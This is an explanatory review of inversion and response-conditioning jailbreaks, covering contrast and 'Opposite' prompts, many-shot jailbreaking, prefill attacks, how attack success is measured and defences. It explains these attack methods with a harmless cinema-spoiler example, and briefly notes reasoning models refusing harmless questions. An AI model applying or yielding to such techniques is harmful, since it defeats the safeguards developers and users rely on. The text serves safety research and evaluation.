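# Inversion and response-conditioning jailbreaks of language models: how they work, why safety training misses them, and how providers have responded

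## What are inversion and response-conditioning jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Inversion prompts and response conditioning are two types of jailbreak. An inversion prompt asks for the opposite of an acceptable answer, either alone or alongside the acceptable one. Response conditioning steers the model's next reply using earlier replies in the conversation, example replies in the prompt, or the opening words of the reply itself. Both can be written in ordinary readable text, and both rely on abilities that developers want a model to have, such as drawing a contrast or following an example.

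### How a chat model arrives at a reply

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product with one factor per token:

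P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

The context is everything that comes before the reply, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the user has pasted in. It appears in every factor, so text added anywhere in the context can change the probability of the entire reply.

Models first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, but this doesn't give them a consistent habit of declining requests. They learn that habit in post-training, when developers show them sample conversations and reward better replies over worse ones. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline requests the developer objects to. It adjusts the same probabilities the model uses to generate any other text, so that refusing such a request becomes likely and complying becomes unlikely. Providers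 may also put separate filters around the model.

Even without a jailbreak, one refusal is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse the same request again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how readily the software picks a less probable token. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests were refused on some runs and partly or fully answered on others. Results were least consistent where the rule itself is vague. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, whereas none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. Some of the inconsistency came from the model that labelled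 the answers, and models of this size are weak evidence about the largest systems.

A language model receives a chat as a single long text. Role tags, which are markers built into the chat format, divide it into system text (the developer's standing instructions), user text and assistant text (the model's own replies). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes what post-training teaches the model about each. System text carries authority, while user text may contain anything, including harmful requests and typing errors. Assistant text is normally well behaved, because it is the part that training optimises.

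With each new message, the application sends the assistant's earlier replies back to the model as context. In this basic arrangement, the model has no other record of what it said. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) explains that developers sometimes write assistant replies themselves to serve as examples. In the experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), a passage's style had more influence than its role tag on which role models internally assigned to it.

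Examples matter because of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. A model given several English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will supply the French. Each example exchange is called a shot. People use the technique for translation, summaries, arithmetic and unusual formats that would be tedious to describe.

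Prefill goes a step further: the developer or user writes the first words of the assistant's answer, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping preambles, enforcing an output format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Some later Claude models reject prefill, according to *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026), but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the whole text. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) points out that they can also switch off any outside filter, which leaves the model's own training as the only safeguard.

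### The two families

Suppose a cinema runs an assistant on its website, and the system prompt forbids it to reveal how any film ends. This week's film is a thriller in which the harbour master turns out to be the smuggler. If a visitor asks outright who the smuggler is, the assistant politely declines to say.

A second visitor asks for a spoiler-free summary together with its opposite. The assistant is meant to provide the first. The request for the second doesn't mention the ending or the smuggler, but a spoiler-free summary is distinguished by leaving the ending out, so its natural opposite is a summary that gives the ending away. The visitor has described the forbidden answer by its relation to a permitted one, and the model has to infer what that answer is.

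That is the paired form of an inversion prompt, which Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) built into a jailbreak and tested in *Turning Logic Against Itself*. The visitor can also leave out the request for an acceptable reply and ask only how the assistant should *not* reply. The CERT Coordination Center's public security notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers a jailbreak of that kind.

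A third visitor pastes in a series of earlier replies in which an assistant gives away the endings of other films, and then asks about the harbour thriller. The cinema's assistant never wrote those replies, but they create a pattern in the context, where each question about a film is followed by its ending. This is response conditioning, and it doesn't involve asking for an opposite. With dozens to hundreds of these examples, or shots, in a long prompt, it is called many-shot jailbreaking, after Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). If the website allowed prefill, a fourth visitor could skip the examples and start the assistant's reply with half a sentence about the last scene, leaving the model to finish it.

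In each case the visitor sets up a context that the spoiler would naturally complete, whether as the other half of a contrast, the next item in a series or the end of a sentence. This makes the spoiler more likely, relative to a refusal, than it would be if the visitor had asked for it outright.

In an inversion prompt, the user describes a relation between two answers, which can be done in a single short message, and the model must interpret and apply it. In response conditioning, the user instead supplies example replies or the beginning of a reply, and relies on the model to continue in the same way. Inversion therefore probably depends on how well a model reasons about contrasts, while the example-based form of conditioning probably depends on how many examples there are and how consistent they look. The two families can also overlap, since a user could fill a prompt with example replies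 that each contain an answer and its opposite.

### How researchers measure success

To test a jailbreak, researchers rewrite a set of harmful requests in the jailbreak's form, collect the model's answers, and have a person or another model judge which answers are harmful. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests whose answers the judge finds harmful.

Such percentages mostly can't be compared between studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate counts requests without showing how many tries each one got. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers who published one method drew 392 answers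 per request with it, then compared it with a rival that got a single answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested plain repetition as an attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, and drew 50 answers to each at a high temperature. They counted a request as a success if at least one answer passed the judge, and 83% did. The study that had compiled the requests reported a 31% success rate for single answers from the same model, and under 60% for most of the elaborate jailbreaks it tried there, each with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a jailbreak's success rate over many attempts is weak evidence that the jailbreak itself helps unless it is higher than the rate from repeating the unaltered request.

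That 83% is partly due to the choice of requests, since many of the 160 were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Running every request with and without the jailbreak, and reporting both rates, helps guard against this problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 264 requests, eight open-weight models and eleven known single-message attacks of various kinds. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them. The second figure alone would overstate the attacks' effect, because the models gave many unsafe answers without them.

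There is also no standard definition of success. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, and they gave as one reason that studies apply different thresholds. Some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and some require that the answer fulfil the harmful aim. If the cinema's assistant responds to the question about the smuggler with a paragraph on harbour architecture, the jailbreak counts as a success under the loosest threshold, even though the answer contains no harmful information.

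Early studies used a loose threshold like this because a program could check it by searching the answer for stock refusal phrases. Newer studies mostly use a language model to judge answers, sometimes with a detailed scoring scheme. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 mixed answers. The best judge, JADES, breaks each request into sub-questions and scores them separately. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time.

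A second set held 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judging prompt from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was 85.5% accurate on this set. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers as harmful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel in the total, giving a success rate of 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. JADES did best on this set too, which counts for more than its first result because the JADES team had compiled the first set.

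Errors need not cancel so kindly. Write *α* for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR for the share of failures it wrongly flags. Then on average:

measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes for the first system and to miss successes for the second, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. The second system then looks safer only because of the judge's errors.

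Some research measures the probability a model assigns to a given forbidden reply instead of relying on a verdict. The usual measure is negative log-likelihood, the logarithm of the reply's probability with the sign reversed, often averaged over tokens. A lower value means a more probable reply. A probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6, and one in two gives about 0.7. The measure shows compliance becoming more likely before the model complies, but it covers only one wording of the reply. Ackerman and Panickssery treat it as a proxy for success and also have judges rate actual answers.

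Answers to inversion prompts are harder to judge because the prompts are designed to produce a mix of harmless and harmful text. An answer may open with a page of sound advice and then give the harmful counterpart. Sachdeva and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate answers to their jailbreak for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, averaged about 1.5, close to harmless. The researchers then extracted the harmful passages by hand from ten samples in each of three test sets and had them rated alone. The passages from GPT-4o averaged about 4.

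Only the first average includes failed attempts, but that can't explain the whole gap. The paper reports that the jailbreak succeeded on GPT-4o about 73% of the time, so if successes deserved a 4 and failures a 1, the first average should have been about 3.2. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the judge letting the safe half of an answer offset the unsafe half, although a harmful passage may also seem worse without the warnings around it. For their main results, Sachdeva and colleagues instead used a yes-or-no question and counted an answer as harmful only when both GPT-4 and a human rater, who was one of the paper's authors, labeled it harmful.

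To handle mixed answers, Maple and colleagues give each answer two separate scores from 0 to 2. One measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. Disapproval lowers only the first score. Under such a scheme, neither the cinema assistant's spoiler-free summary nor a stern remark about people who spoil films would lower the second score of an answer whose second paragraph names the harbour master.

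## Why can asking for the opposite draw out an answer the model would refuse?

A model can reliably follow a rule against revealing something only if it can recognize what the rule forbids. To keep the ending out of a summary, for example, the cinema's assistant has to be able to tell which sentences would give it away. An inversion prompt asks the model to write those sentences.

This explains how a model can infer what the user wants, but not whether it will then give the answer. Evidence on that comes from several different kinds of prompt.

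### From two voices to paired questions

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped the prompts by similarity of wording and named one of the eleven largest groups "Opposite". Prompts in this group tell ChatGPT to answer each question in two roles. The first responds normally, and the second always opposes the first's answer.

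Suppose a visitor sets up two such voices in the cinema's assistant and asks who the smuggler is. The first voice declines to tell, so the second, which has to do the opposite, names the harbour master. If the visitor instead asks whether the film is any good and the first voice calls it tense and well acted, the second can call it dull without revealing a secret. Asking for the opposite therefore draws out forbidden content mainly when the first voice refuses.

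Shen and colleagues used an automated scorer that rated more than 13% of the replies to "Opposite" prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the group built around the original "do anything now" prompt, which tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules. They attribute the high rate to some "Opposite" prompts requiring the model to swear and others having it disparage ChatGPT's first reply. A rude reply needn't contain harmful information, so the toxicity rate is a poor measure of how much harmful information the "Opposite" prompts drew out.

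To measure that, the researchers took five prompts from each of the eleven groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy was meant to rule out. With these prompts, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 68.5% of the time. It answered 41% of the time without them, because many of the questions were not very harmful. For example, it answered nearly all the plain questions about political lobbying. The prompts made far more difference for illegal activity, raising the rate from 5% to 52%. These figures are averages over all eleven groups, most of which have nothing to do with opposites.

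In the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the same prompts worked only 10.3% of the time, while plain questions got an answer 41.6% of the time, so using the prompts was now worse than just asking. The model even refused to add one and one when the question was placed inside one of the prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks, and the refused sum suggests that it reacted to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question inside. Lightly rewording the prompts raised their average success rate to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. A safeguard like this can block a widely copied prompt, but someone who understands the idea of asking for the opposite can write a new one.

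In a simpler form, with no second voice, the user asks how the model should *not* reply to a request, as in the jailbreak that the CERT Coordination Center described in April 2025. The cinema's assistant could describe the bad reply ("I shouldn't name the smuggler"), which gives nothing away, or it could write an example that includes the harbour master's name, which breaks the rule. The outcome depends on whether the model takes the question as a request for a description or for an example, and a helpful assistant has good reason to give examples.

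Sachdeva and colleagues tested another form, which pairs a protective question with a request for its contrast. Someone might ask the cinema's assistant how staff can avoid giving away the ending to people in the queue, and also ask for the contrasting case. The assistant should answer the protective question, which many people ask because they want the protection. The contrast takes its content from the subject of that question, whereas the second voice in a two-voice prompt depends on the model refusing first.

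### How much of the forbidden answer does the permitted one need?

A model does not always have to represent what it excludes. A model that knew nothing about the harbour thriller's ending could still write a summary without spoilers. If the film came out after the model's training data ended, and the system prompt leaves the ending out, an inversion prompt can only produce an invented ending, because inversion brings out only what the model already knows or can work out.

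A model can also represent something without writing it down, just as a person who knows how the film ends can keep quiet about it. A model that refuses a question about the smuggler has in some sense recognised that the question touches the ending, but it only has to notice that the question is about the plot's secret. To write a good spoiler-free summary, it needs to know more, such as that the harbour master's odd hours are a clue and the storm in the opening scene isn't. A more specific permitted task therefore requires the model to use more of the forbidden material.

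How much the answer to a harmful request overlaps with the answer to its opposite probably varies a lot with the subject. Advice on recognising a scam has to explain how the scam works, what the victim sees and why people fall for it. Turning that into a plan for the scam mostly means rewriting it from the scammer's point of view. Advice on getting away from a violent attacker may amount to leaving, locking a door and calling for help, which reveals little about how to carry out an attack. If this is right, inversion should work better for fraud than for violence.

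The order in which a model writes may also matter. When it reaches the contrast, its context contains an instruction to provide one and a page of its own helpful advice on the same subject, so refusing would mean stopping partway through an answer. Prefill creates a similar situation, except that someone else writes the opening. This is an inference from how generation works, and the experiments on contrast questions don't separate it from other possible causes.

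### How often do contrast questions work?

Sachdeva and colleagues released their results in January 2025 and presented them that November at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They took 50 harmful requests from each of three existing test sets, AdvBench, XSTest and MaliciousInstructions, and used language models to turn each request into a protective question with a contrast. They then tested these questions on five main models. The four open-weight models ran without a system prompt, and the software always picked the most probable token, so repeated sampling can't account for the results.

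When asked directly, the models gave harmful answers to 0% to 4% of the requests, depending on the model and the test set. With contrast questions, the rate rose to 26% to 86%, with an average of about 57%. The low baseline makes this result much more informative than the averages for the 2023 prompts, where the models answered many of the questions even without a jailbreak.

The comparison isn't quite even, because a request could get two tries in its contrast form and got only one when asked outright. The first try named the harmful aim in the part that asked for the contrast. If the model didn't give a harmful answer, the second try left the aim out, so that the model had to work it out from the protective question. Sachdeva and colleagues report what share of the successes came from each version, about 79% of them from the one that named the aim. From these shares one can estimate how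 each version did:

| Model | Asked outright | Contrast question, both tries | First try, aim named | Second try, aim unnamed, as a share of the requests left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1% | 37% | 31% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 51% | 36% | 23% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1% | 58% | 53% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 73% | 60% | 32% |

The last two columns are approximate because the published shares don't always match a whole number of successes. Averaged over the five models, the first try alone would have succeeded about 45% of the time, so the extra try explains only a small part of the gap between 57% and 1%.

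The "~44%" in the paper's abstract is how much higher the contrast questions' success rate is than that of existing methods, not the success rate itself. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches their average lead, in percentage points, over the five alternatives in the January version. The contrast questions' rate is 57.3%, and the alternatives, which include asking outright, average 13.2%, a difference of 44.1 points.

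That calculation gives 44 points only if GCG, one of the alternatives, scores zero on GPT-4o. GCG uses a model's internal workings to search for a string of characters that makes compliance more likely, and nobody outside OpenAI can run it on GPT-4o. The paper's own average of 22% for GCG seems to include that zero. GCG averaged 28% over the four models where the researchers could run it, which would reduce the lead to 43 points. This hardly matters for the conclusion, but the average lead also hides two ties, one with GCG on Phi-3 mini and one with a jailbreak called FFA on GPT-4o. FFA, which the researchers added for the conference version, asks for a deliberately false procedure in the hope that the model will supply a true one.

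When Sachdeva and colleagues added GCG's strings to their contrast questions, the average success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% to 25%. They think the strings made the attack easier for a safety-trained model to detect. If so, contrast questions work partly because they look ordinary.

### Fraud, violence and requests that drift

Success varied widely with the type of harm. Contrast questions succeeded on 72% of the fraud and deception requests, 59% of those for illegal activity and 21% of those involving physical harm. The rate for hate, harassment and violence was 66%, but that category had only ten requests. Malware and privacy had two, too few to support any figure. Because fraud and illegal activity made up 111 of the 150 requests, the overall success rate of 57% mostly reflects those two kinds of harm.

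We would expect this gap between fraud and physical harm if advice on avoiding scams overlaps with instructions for scams more than safety advice overlaps with instructions for violence. The gap could also arise because developers train models harder against violence and self-harm, or because of a flaw in how the researchers produced the prompts.

Sometimes the inverted question no longer matches the original request, which Sachdeva and colleagues call an intention shift. They found this in 22% of the inverted questions from XSTest, 6% from AdvBench and 2% from MaliciousInstructions. In XSTest, the shifts came mainly from short requests about physical harm that contained a word such as "kill". The model that wrote the protective questions tended to turn these into vague questions about preventing harm. The contrast of a vague question is also vague, so the target model could answer it fully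 and still miss the original request.

Drift may explain a good part of the gap in success rates between physical harm and fraud, but probably not all of it. Counting one faulty contrast from MaliciousInstructions, about 16 of the 150 prompts had drifted. The five models averaged just under six successes on the 27 requests about physical harm. If all 16 drifted prompts were among those 27 and all of them failed, the success rate on the remaining 11 would be about 53%. That is still well below the 72% for fraud, even though this assumption gives drift the largest possible effect. The rest of the gap could come from stricter training or from protective advice that contains less to invert. The vague questions are a sign that violence is harder to invert usefully, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

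Because of drift, the main results also understate what a careful person could do with some requests. Sachdeva and colleagues compared contrast questions they wrote by hand with the automatic ones. The handwritten questions did about 12 points better on XSTest and 6 points better on MaliciousInstructions, but 18 points worse on AdvBench. On average, the two did equally well.

### Does better reasoning make a model easier to invert?

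Sachdeva and colleagues argue that contrast questions work by exploiting a model's ability to reason. A model has to understand what the protective question guards against and then construct the opposite answer, so a model that reasons better should produce the harmful answer more often. If reasoning ability were the only factor, this jailbreak would become steadily more effective as models improve.

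Their main evidence is a comparison of smaller and larger models from the same developers, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The larger models were more vulnerable by about 12 points on AdvBench, 8 on XSTest and 10 on MaliciousInstructions. On a set of 50 requests, that is four to six more harmful answers from each larger model. In one of their examples, the smaller Llama declined to explain how to get away with vandalism, while the larger one gave instructions in reply to the same prompt.

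Size is an imperfect measure of reasoning, though. Larger models also know more and follow instructions better, and Sachdeva and colleagues mention instruction-following as a reason for the difference. The OpenAI models compared, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, differ in much more than size. Among the five main models, the attack's success didn't consistently rise with size. Contrast questions worked more often on Phi-3 mini, the smallest, than on Gemma 2 9B or Llama 2 7B.

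The explanation doesn't fit well with the attacks that succeeded when the prompt named the harmful aim. In those cases the model had little to infer, because the user had said what the contrast should be about. Writing the answer took the same knowledge as answering a direct request, which the model nearly always refused. The difference was that the harmful request was now attached to a protective one, so the model seems more likely to have failed to recognise the request as harmful than to have been led to the answer by its own reasoning.

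The second tries are better evidence for the researchers' view because the user didn't name the aim, so the model had to infer it. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests left after the first try, and GPT-4o to 32%. Phi-3 mini did so for only 11%, even though it had given harmful answers more than half the time when the prompt named the aim. Caution alone is therefore unlikely to explain its low figure. The model may have been worse at working out the unstated aim.

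That reading is open to doubt because each model was tested on a different set of leftover requests. Phi-3 mini had already answered most of the easy ones, and the rest may have been the ones it was most likely to refuse. Ruling this out would require trying the unnamed version on every request, including those where the first try had worked. Even so, the contrast with GPT-4o is hard to dismiss, because GPT-4o had answered even more requests on the first try and still answered about a third of the rest.

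FFA also asks for an answer by its relation to another answer. It worked 73% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, but never on the other three models. One of those was Llama 3.1 8B, on which two thirds of the contrast questions worked. If one general capacity for reasoning made models vulnerable to indirect requests, the two jailbreaks should have produced more similar results.

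Reasoning can also help a model resist the jailbreak. When Sachdeva and colleagues instructed the models to examine a request for harmful intent before answering, the success rate fell almost to zero. At least two separate abilities are therefore involved: working out what the contrast would be, which helps the attacker, and recognizing what the answer could be used for, which helps the defender. A larger model may be better at both, and how often the jailbreak works depends on which ability the model applies when it reads the request.

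On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the researchers' explanation. A model needs some skill to complete an inversion when the prompt leaves the harmful half unstated, and the weaker models they tested seem to have lacked it. But most of the successful attacks didn't require that skill. The results give no reason to expect the success rate to keep rising as models improve.

### What do newer models do?

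The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, several generations before those in use at the end of 2026. Sachdeva and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because of the cost, and they tried only single messages. Their results therefore show that safety training at the time often failed to cover contrast questions, but they don't measure the success rate a user would see today.

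Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Involuntary Jailbreak*, tested a related idea on the leading models of August 2025. They sent each model the same prompt 100 times, and the prompt named no particular harm. More than 90 of the 100 attempts succeeded on most of the models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1. The threshold was low, since an attempt counted if just one of its ten outputs was unsafe, but the judge also flagged 853 of 1,000 outputs from GPT-4.1, 752 of 1,000 from Grok 4 and 601 of 1,000 from Claude Opus 4.1.

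The full prompt also has the model refuse harmless questions, which makes it look like a case of inversion. Guo and colleagues tested a version without this part. Successful attempts went from 91 to 94 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 93 to 94 for Grok 4 and from 94 to 90 for GPT-4.1. The number of unsafe outputs changed more, but in no consistent direction. The published averages imply about 120 more for Grok 4 and about 110 fewer for GPT-4.1. Reversing the treatment of harmless questions was evidently not what made this jailbreak work. The test doesn't show that asking for material a model should refuse is harmless in itself, because the shortened prompt still asked for it.

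Guo and colleagues also found that weaker models often failed to produce unsafe answers because they couldn't follow the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini mixed up the safe and unsafe questions, and Llama 3.3 70B produced only safe ones. This fits the modest version of the reasoning explanation, that a model must be able to carry out an elaborate request before the request can do any damage.

OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, resisted the prompt. They may have detected its purpose, but they also refused many plainly harmless questions when the researchers removed the unsafe part, so they may have been reacting to the unusual format. However, the survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were more exploitable than standard models when prompts combined several common jailbreak techniques. The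 experimenters attributed this to the explicit reasoning. Since o1 resisted one type of prompt but was more exploitable with another, the type of prompt must matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

More recently, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, and tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Another language model, trained for the purpose, generated the attacks. On one benchmark, single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts per task, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The decline is small and didn't appear in every part of the benchmark. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, single attempts succeeded most often at high effort.

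This is only indirect evidence about inversion. A hidden instruction usually states what the attacker wants, so extra reasoning mainly gives the model a better chance of noticing that the instruction doesn't belong. With a contrast question, the model could use the extra reasoning to work out the half the user left unsaid.

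## How do examples in the prompt change what a model will say?

Example replies in a prompt show the model the kind of answer the user wants, rather than describing it as an inversion prompt does. If a visitor pastes in a single exchange where an assistant reveals a film's ending, the cinema's assistant will probably still decline to name the smuggler. In 2023 researchers began to measure how adding more exchanges changes the odds that a model will answer.

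Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put up to 20 harmful exchanges before a harmful request. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, complied with none of the requests in the AdvBench set after one example, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. Vicuna, a small open-weight model, complied with 1% without examples and 87% after ten. The examples came from the same set as the test requests, which probably raised compliance. On HarmBench, another widely used set, GPT-4 complied with 11% of requests without examples and 65% after 20.

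Examples can also make a model refuse more often. Wei and colleagues put one or two exchanges in which the assistant refuses ahead of the user's message. GCG adversarial strings, found by searching on other models, worked on Vicuna for 60% of requests without these refusals and 4% with two of them. The refusals helped less when the attacker also used examples. Ten harmful examples succeeded on 87% of requests without the refusals and 56% with two of them.

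The position of an example seems to matter too. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that one fixed safe example at the very end of the prompt substantially lowers the success of many-shot jailbreaking. The effect of a few examples on safety also depends on the kind of system prompt the developer uses, according to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026).

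### From five examples to 256

Early experiments could use only a few examples because context windows, which limit how much text a model can process at once, were small. Vicuna had room for 15 examples. At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, and Anthropic had tested the effect of filling that space with hundreds of examples.

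The main target was Claude 2.0, Anthropic's own model. One test used harmful requests in four categories. Another used yes-or-no questions to test for malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and a third used harmless questions to see whether the model would answer with insults. In each test, the examples showed an assistant behaving in the unwanted way.

In its summary of the results, Anthropic reports that the attack didn't work at all with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The detailed figures for the harmful requests, which stop at 205 examples, show a gradual rise:

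| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

"Consistently" therefore means that the attack worked in every category, not on every request. The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. A developer who tested Claude 2.0 with only four examples would have found almost nothing wrong.

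The number of examples needed depends on the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples, so five is not a general threshold. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. But those answers were only yes or no, which takes no harmful knowledge, so this result is weaker evidence about dangerous instructions than the results in the table.

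The basic form of the attack also requires access to the model's programming interface (API), because consumer sites such as ChatGPT don't let users insert invented replies into the conversation history.

### The power law

Besides success rates, Anthropic's researchers measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful replies. They found that it follows a power law:

expected negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

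Here *n* is the number of shots, and "expected" means averaged over many requests and sets of examples. *C* sets how improbable the harmful reply is at the start, since with one shot the formula gives C + K. The exponent *α* determines how quickly the reply becomes more probable as shots are added. *K* is the floor that the curve approaches as *n* grows.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

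log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α·log n

The slope of the line depends on the exponent, and the intercept is log C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is zero and the attacker wants to bring the negative log-likelihood of one reply down to 1, which is a probability of about 37%. The attacker then needs n = C^(1/α) shots:

| C | α | Probability of the reply after one shot | Shots needed |
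|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,000 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 in 9 million | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1 in 3,000 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1 in 3,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 0 | 1 in 3,000 | no number is enough |

Doubling C makes the harmful reply about 3,000 times less probable after one shot, so a developer who tested the model with short prompts would see a large improvement. However, the attacker needs only four times as many shots to overcome it. Halving α doesn't change the one-shot result, but the attacker then needs 64 times as many shots.

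This is why the exponent matters more than the intercept. At a given exponent, doubling C multiplies the required shots by a fixed factor, 2^(1/α), whereas the required number grows without limit as α approaches zero. Anthropic's researchers also point out that each unit added to the intercept multiplies the required shots, which is consistent with the table because the intercept is log C. With α at 0.5, adding one to log C multiplies C by about 2.7 and the required shots by about 7.4.

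In experiments by Anthropic's researchers, ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. A higher intercept can still stop the attack if the context window is small. If a prompt has room for only 100 shots, raising the number needed from 64 to 256 is enough. But expanding the window from 4,000 tokens to a million gives an attacker 250 times as much room, which at an α of 0.5 would cancel out a nearly sixteenfold increase in C. An attacker may also be able to lower the intercept. When the researchers combined many-shot jailbreaking with another known jailbreak, harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length they tested.

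A higher floor would help as well. If K were 3 in the invented example, the reply's probability would never exceed about 5%.

The law describes the probability of a particular reply, so it doesn't directly predict an attack success rate. When Anthropic's researchers summed the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in replies of several paragraphs, the totals ran to several hundred. Any exact wording therefore remains extremely improbable, even when the model gives some harmful answer most of the time. At very low numbers of shots, a variant of the law that levels off at both ends fits better.

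Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, so they picked up the pattern from fewer examples. But on one set of factual questions and one set of school mathematics problems, an older family of models had the same exponent at every size, and size affected only the floor.

### Do the examples have to match the request?

Someone who wants a dangerous answer may have no similar answers to use as examples, so Anthropic's researchers tried examples on other subjects. When the final request was about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. For most categories, leaving out the matching examples reduced the success rate, but the rate still rose with the number of examples.

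In the cinema case, a long run of romance spoilers might show only that the assistant gives away romances. If the examples also include the prize-draw answers and next month's unannounced programme, they suggest that the assistant answers whatever anyone asks. Spoiling the harbour thriller fits that broader pattern, even though no example mentions a thriller.

Anthropic's researchers varied the format of the examples by swapping the labels for user and assistant, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept but had little effect on the slope. The researchers also used unrelated words as labels and looked at the model's internal activity. Over the first few exchanges, the model came to represent the new labels much like the real ones, so it was learning from the context who was speaking.

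The power law for harmful replies also appeared in ordinary tasks. Anthropic's researchers gave the base model behind Claude 2.0, which had not yet gone through post-training, examples from six sets of logic, trivia and common-sense questions. The correct answers became more probable along the same kind of curve as the number of examples grew.

This similarity is evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is a case of in-context learning. If so, weakening the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt would also make it worse at translation, formatting and other tasks that people use examples for.

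Matching curves don't prove that the same internal mechanism is at work in both cases. Anthropic's researchers built a simplified mathematical model in which one component averages information from all n examples. As n grows, random differences between examples cancel out, and the gap between the success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They then described another mechanism, in which the marker at the start of the text gets a smaller share of the model's attention as examples are added. This also gives a gap proportional to 1/n, so the curve can't be used to tell which mechanism a real model uses.

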